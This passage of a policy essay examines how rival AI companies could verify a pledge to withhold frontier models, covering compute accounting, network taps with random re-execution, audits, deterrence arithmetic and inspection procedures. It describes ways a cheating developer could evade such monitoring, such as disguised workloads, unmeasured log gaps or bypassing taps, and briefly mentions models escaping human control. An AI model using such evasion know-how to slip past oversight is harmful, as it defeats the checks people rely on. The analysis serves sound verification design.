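Another approach is compute accounting. The company records everything its chips have done, and the inspector checks parts of the record, if necessary by repeating some of the work on a computer that both sides trust. The company then shows that the remaining unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. This can work for training because a large run needs so many chip-hours, but a very small unexplained remainder could be enough to use the system internally.

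Scher and Thiergart say that monitoring every running copy of a model is critical to many policy goals but difficult. Their most promising suggestion is to use strong security to keep the weights in one data centre and monitor that site closely. A company withholding a finished model could do this more easily than a company selling one, because it wouldn't need copies in data centres around the world to serve customers. It could then give its auditor access to the site's records.

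### Checking random samples of the work

In a 2026 Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya argues that totals, such as the number of operations in a training run or the share of computing spent on training, are not enough to catch covert development or use. He wants a system that could enforce a list of approved models even when a company uses its models only internally.

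He proposes adding equipment to existing data centres. In outline, it would work like this:

1. Network taps record everything that enters or leaves a group of chips. They send the inspector only hashes, so the data stay with the company.
2. The company keeps the original data and a list of what work the chips were doing at each time.
3. The inspector later picks some of the hashes at random.
4. The company puts the matching data into an isolated set of computers on its own premises. At least three separate systems examine the data, one trusted by the company, one by the inspector and one by a third party.
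5. These computers repeat the work with the model that the company says it used. If the answers don't match, either something has gone wrong technically or the company has not told the truth.
6. Only the agreed result leaves the room.

Repeating recorded work could reveal a substitution that power meters miss. If staff ran the withheld model but recorded it under an older model's name, repeating the work with the older model should give different answers.

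Random checks can also find fairly rare violations. If a share *p* of the records breaks the rules and the inspector checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In the example, the 2,000 chips do about 0.3% of the site's work. If that work accounts for 0.3% of the records, 1,000 random checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. For a given share, the number of checks needed doesn't grow with the size of the data centre, so this could be practical even at a very large site.

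But the calculation assumes that the taps have captured all the work, that a check always detects a violation in the work it examines, and that the use continues throughout the period. If the staff used the 2,000 chips for only one hour in a 14-day wait, the same 1,000 checks would have less than a 1% chance of detecting that use. An inspector would do better to check more often on the machines that hold the withheld weights.

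Cankaya's system could easily check whether a model is on an approved list. Partial bans would be harder to verify, as they usually are, because deciding whether a model's answers show a forbidden use takes judgement.

With network taps, checking use could be easier than checking training. Inspectors can place taps around a few hundred chips that are answering requests, because relatively little data enters or leaves the group. Training sends far more data between chips, so inspectors would need faster taps or a boundary around a much larger part of the site. Training is otherwise easier to check because of its size, but size matters less once inspectors can examine individual pieces of work.

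Nobody has built the whole system. Cankaya calls his paper a working draft and asks experts to find its mistakes. Stock exchanges already use commercial network taps, but engineers still have to test the proposed cross-checks against someone determined to cheat. They also need to stop data from bypassing the taps, for instance through radio signals or power lines. Cankaya's target is for the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

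### What works now and what needs development

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude that countries could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, although some agreements would need a lot of new equipment. They also find that detailed rules for mobile devices such as AI weapons would remain very hard to check, and that research and policy work done now would make later agreements cheaper and safer to verify.

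The Oxford-led team deliberately made pessimistic assumptions. It assumed that developers can split training across many data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may quickly get much more from the same chips. It also assumed that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that agreements may have to cover even that work in detail.

On these assumptions, the report concludes that nobody can verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but that governments could do so after five years of serious effort. It describes two approaches. One uses confidential computing, the protected environments that some AI chips already offer. The other uses new network equipment to record hashes of all traffic. Both require a neutral data centre where the parties can check the hidden data without seeing it.

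A pledge between companies should be easier to verify in some respects. OpenAI and Anthropic could leave military work out of their agreement, although the assumptions about split training and better algorithms apply to companies too. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, though not for protecting state secrets from a major power. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated how several organisations can inspect a program and run it on private data without revealing the data to each other.

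That demonstration shows that a company can prove something about a computation it chooses to present. To prove that it never ran a withheld model, the company would have to account for all its other chips.

The methods compare roughly as follows:

| Evidence | Large training run | Running models at scale | One particular model | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power supply | Shows only whether there is enough capacity | Shows only capacity | No | In use |
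| Chip sales and total cloud spending | Shows only whether there is enough capacity | Shows only capacity | No | In use |
| A cloud provider's customer records | Often enough to raise suspicion | Yes, in total | Rarely | Records exist, but are confidential |
| Power and workload measurements | Probably, unless the company disguises it well | Probably | No | Needs development and testing |
| Network taps with random checks | Yes, in principle | Yes, in principle | Yes, in principle | Parts exist; nobody has built the full system |
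| Security features on chips | Yes, in principle | Yes, in principle | Yes, in principle | Limited versions exist; security is doubtful |

Scher and Thiergart say that the vast majority of the methods they describe need years of research before anyone can use them. Companies that want to check a pledge this winter will have to use simpler ones. They do have an advantage over most governments, because they are starting to admit outside evaluators who can compare different sets of records.

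An auditor could get the bills for a 14-day wait directly from the company's cloud providers and compare them with its usage logs. A company that rents 100,000 chips for 14 days pays for 33.6 million chip-hours. If the logs account for 99% of those hours, the missing 1% is still enough to run 1,000 chips for the whole period, so the auditor should follow up even small differences. If the company logged its use of the withheld model under another name, the bills would still match the logs, so the auditor would also need to repeat some of the logged work.

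## Whether secret internal use defeats verification

The main argument against verifying mutual restraint is that a company can keep its best model off the market, use it in secret and pull ahead while its rivals wait. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges the danger, describing the incentive to "defect quietly" during a joint pause as enormous, because a company that carries on could inherit the lead. The argument has four premises:

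1. Internal use gives a company most of the competitive gain from a new model.
2. Outsiders can't see internal use.
3. The company controls the evidence.
4. The gain arrives before anyone discovers the breach.

If all four premises were true, a company that kept its word would lose to one that broke it, and no sensible company would rely on a rival's pledge. But some are much stronger than others, and two depend on how much access the companies give auditors.

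### How much a company gains

The incentive to keep the best systems internal was already clear in April 2025, when Apollo Research published *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). The report pointed out that AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers. A company whose models could do their work might go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, and its income from selling access to models could soon look small by comparison. It would also have a reason to keep its best models from competitors, who could otherwise buy access and benefit from them too. The report warned that companies might therefore release less, and might use some models only internally throughout their service.

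Stix and colleagues admitted that they had little public evidence about internal use. They noted that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and that the company finished Voice Engine, a speech model, in late 2022 but made it public only in early 2024. Long delays like these can also be a sign of caution, and their report commended OpenAI for using the Voice Engine prototype for safety research.

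So far, companies have not cut back on releases. Google launched four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). But OpenAI and Anthropic have withheld models stronger than the ones they sell, so the report was right about looking for the best systems among unreleased models.

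Newer evidence shows that internal use has become heavy. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher there used more than $600 of AI agents' work a day in mid-August, at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. At Anthropic, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that Claude Mythos Preview let people produce about four times as much as they would without AI.

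Both companies warn against reading these figures as the speed of progress. Anthropic thinks the code figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and that the true benefit in March was somewhat lower than the poll result. It also reports that human review of code has become a new bottleneck. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the whole. If AI makes half of the work eight times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job takes 0.5 + 0.5/8, or about 56%, of the original time. That is a speedup of about 1.8, close to the figure of just under two in Anthropic's confidential risk report.

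In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although AI was automating some of the work. On November 29, however, The News International reported that Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

These accounts may be compatible. AI wrote more than 75% of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions, so AI could have contributed a great deal while the pace of work still depended on people. The two statements also had different purposes. A safety report that finds rapid acceleration invites calls for restrictions, while an executive explaining a busy launch schedule has good reason to praise the technology. A rival could not learn from either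 statement how much Google would gain by cheating.

Outside experts also disagree. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on a workshop about automating AI research, some observers see companies' use of AI as a step towards full automation, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing tools.

For a pledge, though, the important figure is how much the withheld model would speed up research beyond what the company's permitted models already do. Suppose the permitted models double the pace of research and the withheld one would raise it to two and a half times. In a 14-day breach, the company would do work that would otherwise take it 17.5 days, a gain of three and a half days. A 90-day breach would gain it about three weeks.

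On August 7, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training work that OpenAI analysed. Chips allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. The researchers kept working with other models, though this work may have been less useful. A company that withholds its best model therefore gives up less than the model's full value, and a company that secretly keeps using it also gains less than that.

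For now, the premise that internal use provides most of the gain seems too strong for a wait of a few weeks, especially since a company earns nothing from customers for a model it hides. The premise may well be right for a system that can run its own research programme without people. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

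### What outsiders miss

Outsiders mostly can't see internal use. Competitors took about a month to hear of Claude Mythos, and a finished model running on 2,000 chips would use only about 0.3% of a very large data centre.

Watching for a public release doesn't help detect secret use either. Suppose OpenAI thinks there is a 20% chance that Anthropic is secretly using a model during a 14-day wait. Anthropic would not release the model in that time even if it were cheating, because it would not risk getting caught. Seeing no release therefore leaves OpenAI's estimate at 20%.

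One reply is that large-scale use involves too many people to stay secret. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026 the median active user in its research department was using the Codex coding agent 56 times as much as in November 2025, compared with 32 times as much in customer support and 13 times in the legal department. If a withheld model spread across a company's departments in the same way, hundreds of employees would know about it.

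The chance that someone reports a breach depends on how many people know about it. If each person who knew had a 0.5% chance of reporting it during the wait, and they decided independently, there would be a 78% chance of at least one report from 300 people but only a 5% chance from ten. Colleagues influence each other, though, so a loyal team of 300 might all keep quiet. A small team can also do far more than it once could. OpenAI put about 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, and ten engineers with that many agents might get as much done as a large department.

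A small team secretly using the system would still have to get its discoveries into the company's next model. OpenAI describes this work as designing an improvement, writing tests for it, building the software to try it at scale, looking for bugs and unsafe behaviour, and integrating what works into a main training run. Other people would see the improvement arrive. The team could claim to have found it with an older model, so an auditor should pick a few important improvements and ask for the experiments that led to them. Real research produces failed attempts, so the company would need to explain an idea that appeared without any the day after a waiting period ended.

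### Who holds the evidence

Amodei has partly conceded that developers control the evidence. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights his remark about Anthropic's long safety reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". METR's review of one of those reports showed that such omissions can matter.

A company may also lack the evidence itself. The essay *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* argues that, unless a company says otherwise, people should assume it can't see all the ways its staff use its models. It recommends that companies at least log all internal use of their frontier models, analyse the logs afterwards and follow up anything worrying. The logs would mainly serve to catch models that misbehave, but they would also help an auditor catch staff who break a pledge.

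Some useful records clearly exist, because OpenAI had to know how many chips each class of model was using before and after August 7 to measure the effect of its restrictions on Astra. An auditor who arrived in September could have used those records to check the week in question, without anyone having to watch the work as it happened. If the company had also sent the auditor a daily hash of its logs, it could not have rewritten them later without detection.

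Internal usage records have gaps, however. OpenAI notes that its figures on coding agents cover most but not all of their use, and a developer cheating carefully would keep to the unmeasured part. A class of models may also include both a withheld checkpoint and permitted ones. Finally, the records depend on how experiments are labeled. OpenAI reports that most Astra-class experiments between July 20 and August 6, measured by chips, were meant to test safety and security improvements. An auditor would have to establish who assigned that purpose and what the remaining experiments were for.

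The company doesn't control all the evidence, since its cloud providers keep their own billing records and staff can contradict their managers in interviews. The premise is therefore right about a company that only publishes reports. It is much weaker for a company that has agreed in advance which records an auditor may copy and that refusing to hand them over breaches the agreement.

### How much a clean audit is worth

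Suppose an audit catches 60% of breaches and wrongly flags 5% of honest companies. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has yet measured how accurate such an audit would be.

Suppose that of 1,000 companies in Anthropic's position, 200 are cheating and 800 are honest. The audit misses 40% of the cheats, so it clears 80 of them, along with 760 of the honest companies. Cheats make up 80 of the 840 cleared companies, so after a clean result OpenAI should lower its estimate of the chance that Anthropic is cheating from 20% to about 9.5%.

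If a second auditor is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, it clears 32 of the remaining 80 cheats and 722 of the 760 honest companies. The estimated chance that a company cleared by both auditors is cheating falls to 32 out of 754, or about 4.2%.

But two auditors may well miss the same things, since they might both work from the company's own list of data centres or use the same AI model to read transcripts. Suppose that 60 of the 200 cheats run the withheld model at a rented site that neither auditor knows about. Each auditor catches six in seven of the other 140, and so still catches 60% of all the cheats. After two clean audits, about 63 cheats remain among 785 cleared companies, or 8%, so the second audit has added very little.

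| What OpenAI learns | Estimated chance that Anthropic is cheating |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% |
| No release during the wait | 20% |
| One clean audit | 9.5% |
| Two clean audits with independent mistakes | 4.2% |
| Two clean audits with the shared blind spot | 8.0% |

The companies should therefore choose a second auditor who works differently. If the first starts from Anthropic's usage logs, the second could start from the cloud providers' bills.

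Whether 9.5% is low enough depends on how much OpenAI would lose by being wrong. In the earlier example, a rival that cheats for 14 days gains three and a half days. A 9.5% chance of that sets OpenAI back about eight hours on average, which seems a small loss in exchange for two weeks in which both companies can test a dangerous model. Partial evidence would be enough to keep such a pact going, unless the 9.5% were the chance of losing the whole race.

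### Whether discovery comes too late

The premise about timing is the hardest to answer. If auditors have a 5% chance each week of discovering a continuing breach, their chance of catching it within *t* weeks is 1 − 0.95ᵗ, which is only about 10% for a 14-day wait. If a later review of the logs finds 60% of the breaches missed at the time, the chance of eventually catching the breach rises to about 64%.

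| Length of breach | Chance of catching it while it lasts | Chance after a later log review |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 10% | 64% |
| 60 days | 36% | 74% |
| 90 days | 48% | 79% |

Longer waits give auditors more time, but they also give a developer that cheats more time to benefit. A log review can't undo research already done with the withheld system. If Anthropic cheated in January, for example, it might already have used the results in its next model by the time OpenAI found out.

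At today's pace, that delay is probably tolerable. But Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* that the first systems able to fully automate AI development could perhaps create far more advanced ones within months, even without extra chips. A fixed number of chips would slow this down by limiting how many experiments can run at once, and so would training each new generation, which may take months. Forethought thinks companies could plausibly work around both limits, for example by making experiments and training runs more efficient.

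If Forethought is right, a 90-day breach could decide the race, and a review in the fourth month would come too late. Having to train a new model provides some protection, because a large training run is easier to notice. But if the system could make big improvements without one, auditors would have to prevent its use. For instance, the company could encrypt the weights and let the auditor hold part of the key, so that neither could run the model alone. The auditor would still have to make sure that no other copy existed.

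### When cheating stops paying

Auditors don't have to catch every breach. They need to make cheating a bad bet. Let *G* be what a company gains by cheating, *p* the chance that somebody catches it, and *L* what it loses if that happens. The cheat gets *G* either way and loses *L* with probability *p*, so its expected profit is *G* − *pL*. Cheating stops paying when

*pL* > *G*.

If secret use has a 10% chance of being discovered, the loss from being caught has to be more than ten times the gain to deter it. If a later log review raises the chance to 64%, a loss of 1.6 times the gain is enough. Even at 64%, California's maximum fine would deter only breaches worth less than about $640,000.

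The loss can come partly from the rivals' response. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use a payoff table to illustrate the view that countries should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as able as the most competent people in every kind of mental work. Applied to two companies, the payoffs to the first one look like this:

| | Rival waits | Rival races |
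|---|---|---|
| **Company waits** | 3 | 0 |
| **Company races** | 4 | 2 |

A company that cheats in secret gets 4 instead of 3, a gain of 1. If the rival finds out and starts racing too, the cheating company's payoff drops from 4 to 2, a loss of 2. The condition therefore requires a chance of discovery above 50%, which none of the three waits reaches without a later log review. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the companies would need an extra penalty worth at least 8 on the same scale. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes, so the exact thresholds aren't important, but the example suggests that the threat of a renewed race is a weak deterrent when breaches are hard to find.

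Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present this table to argue against it. They think supporters of racing underestimate the chance of a catastrophe, which would also harm the winner, and overestimate what the winner would gain. If executives agreed, they might value racing ahead alone at less than 3. They would then be in an assurance game, where *G* is negative, and the auditors would not have to rely on punishment.

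The companies could set the penalty in days so that they don't have to put a price on the research. If a company used a withheld model for 14 days, they could make it withhold its next model for longer than everyone else. Assuming each day of use is worth about the same, the extra wait has to exceed 14 days divided by the chance of discovery, which is about 22 days if the chance is 64% and 140 days if it is 10%. A company that has cheated once might also cheat during the extra wait, so it would be safer to delay a product launch, which everyone can see, for long enough to cost the company at least as much.

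False alarms weaken deterrence, because a company that might be punished even if it is honest has less to lose by cheating. If auditors caught 10% of cheaters and the companies punished 5% of honest firms, cheating would raise a company's chance of punishment by only five percentage points. The loss needed to deter cheating would then double, from ten times the gain from cheating to twenty.

The condition also assumes that a penalty can still hurt a company that cheated. A company that expected to win the race within 90 days might not care about a fine or a delayed product afterwards. Secret internal use is therefore a strong objection to relying on penalties once AI can automate its own development. It is a much weaker objection to short waits now, provided that the auditors can search the logs.

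### Responding to a suspected breach

Suppose Anthropic's auditor finds 40 minutes of unexplained use on January 19. OpenAI should not immediately assume that Anthropic has cheated. With the accuracy assumed earlier, an audit of the 1,000 imaginary companies flags 120 of the 200 cheats and 40 of the 800 honest companies, so 75% of flagged companies are cheats. If OpenAI had started from a 5% chance of cheating rather than 20%, only 39% of flagged companies would be cheats.

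The auditor should first ask the company for an explanation, due in perhaps two days. As soon as it is asked, the company should stop deleting logs and messages, including any it would normally discard. An ordinary explanation may be easy to check, for example that an automated system called the wrong model or that an engineer ran a permitted safety test from an unlisted account.

If the explanation fails, any party could call for a special inspection, in which a second auditor examines the disputed machines, people and dates. If the second auditor is as accurate as the first, makes mistakes independently of the first, and also flags the company, the chance that a breach occurred rises from 75% to about 97%.

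Nuclear inspectors have a similar power. In February 1993, the International Atomic Energy Agency requested a special inspection of two sites in North Korea, after finding that the country's account of its plutonium didn't match the evidence. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors never resolved their questions about the sites, but other governments learned a good deal from the refusal. AI companies should agree beforehand on what happens if one of them refuses an inspection, so that nobody has to negotiate it during a crisis.

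OpenAI also has to decide when to abandon its own restraint. Suppose it believes that wrongly ending a working pact would be three times as bad as continuing to wait while Anthropic cheats. It should abandon restraint only if it thinks the chance of cheating is above 75%. A single flag puts its estimate right at that threshold, so it has good reason to wait for the inspection.

Even after a confirmed breach, OpenAI could suspend its restraint in stages:

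1. It keeps its own model withheld but announces that it won't renew its pledge on the same terms.
2. If Anthropic doesn't stop and accept the penalty, OpenAI allows a small team to use the model for listed research tasks, with full logging.
3. If the breach continues after a fixed period, OpenAI ends the restriction on research use.

Each stage gives Anthropic a reason to return to compliance, and OpenAI can easily reverse the first two. The stages also leave time to consider whether resuming is wise. If OpenAI withheld its model because the model might escape human control, Anthropic's cheating has not made it any safer, and OpenAI would do better to press for penalties and keep withholding it. A company that made its pledge unconditional to reduce its antitrust risk would have to keep withholding until the current period ended, even if its rival cheated.

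The companies should expect false alarms even if they all comply. If auditors checked six honest companies every month and 5% of the checks raised a false alarm, there would be between three and four false alarms a year on average, so a pact that collapsed at the first one would not last long.

Rumours deserve even more caution. On September 13, the day after Amodei's first pacing essay, 凤凰网's *Google被传接近实现“递归自我改进”突破 AI行业减速呼声引发新争议* (2026) reported market talk that Google DeepMind was close to recursive self-improvement. The article said that Google had not confirmed this. A competitor that believed the rumour could have sped up its own research, and Google might then have heard and done the same. A month later, Google's own safety report found no significant acceleration overall. That report doesn't settle the matter, because Google wrote it, but the rumour included no model, date or use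 that an auditor could have checked.

A company might also invent an accusation to distract a rival's engineers before a launch, learn something from the inspection, or find an excuse for breaking its own pledge. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand an inspection of another, but the treaty organisation's Executive Council can block a frivolous or abusive request by a three-quarters vote.

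An AI pact could give this job to a small panel on which neither the accuser nor the accused has a vote. The accuser would have to name the model, the approximate dates and the forbidden use, and provide some evidence, although it could keep an employee's identity confidential. It would also have to keep its own pledge until the inspection ended, so that it could not gain an advantage just by making an accusation. Only the auditor would see the accused company's records. The panel could make an accuser pay for the inspection if it had knowingly made a false claim, but it should not punish honest mistakes, because that would discourage companies and their staff from reporting real suspicions.
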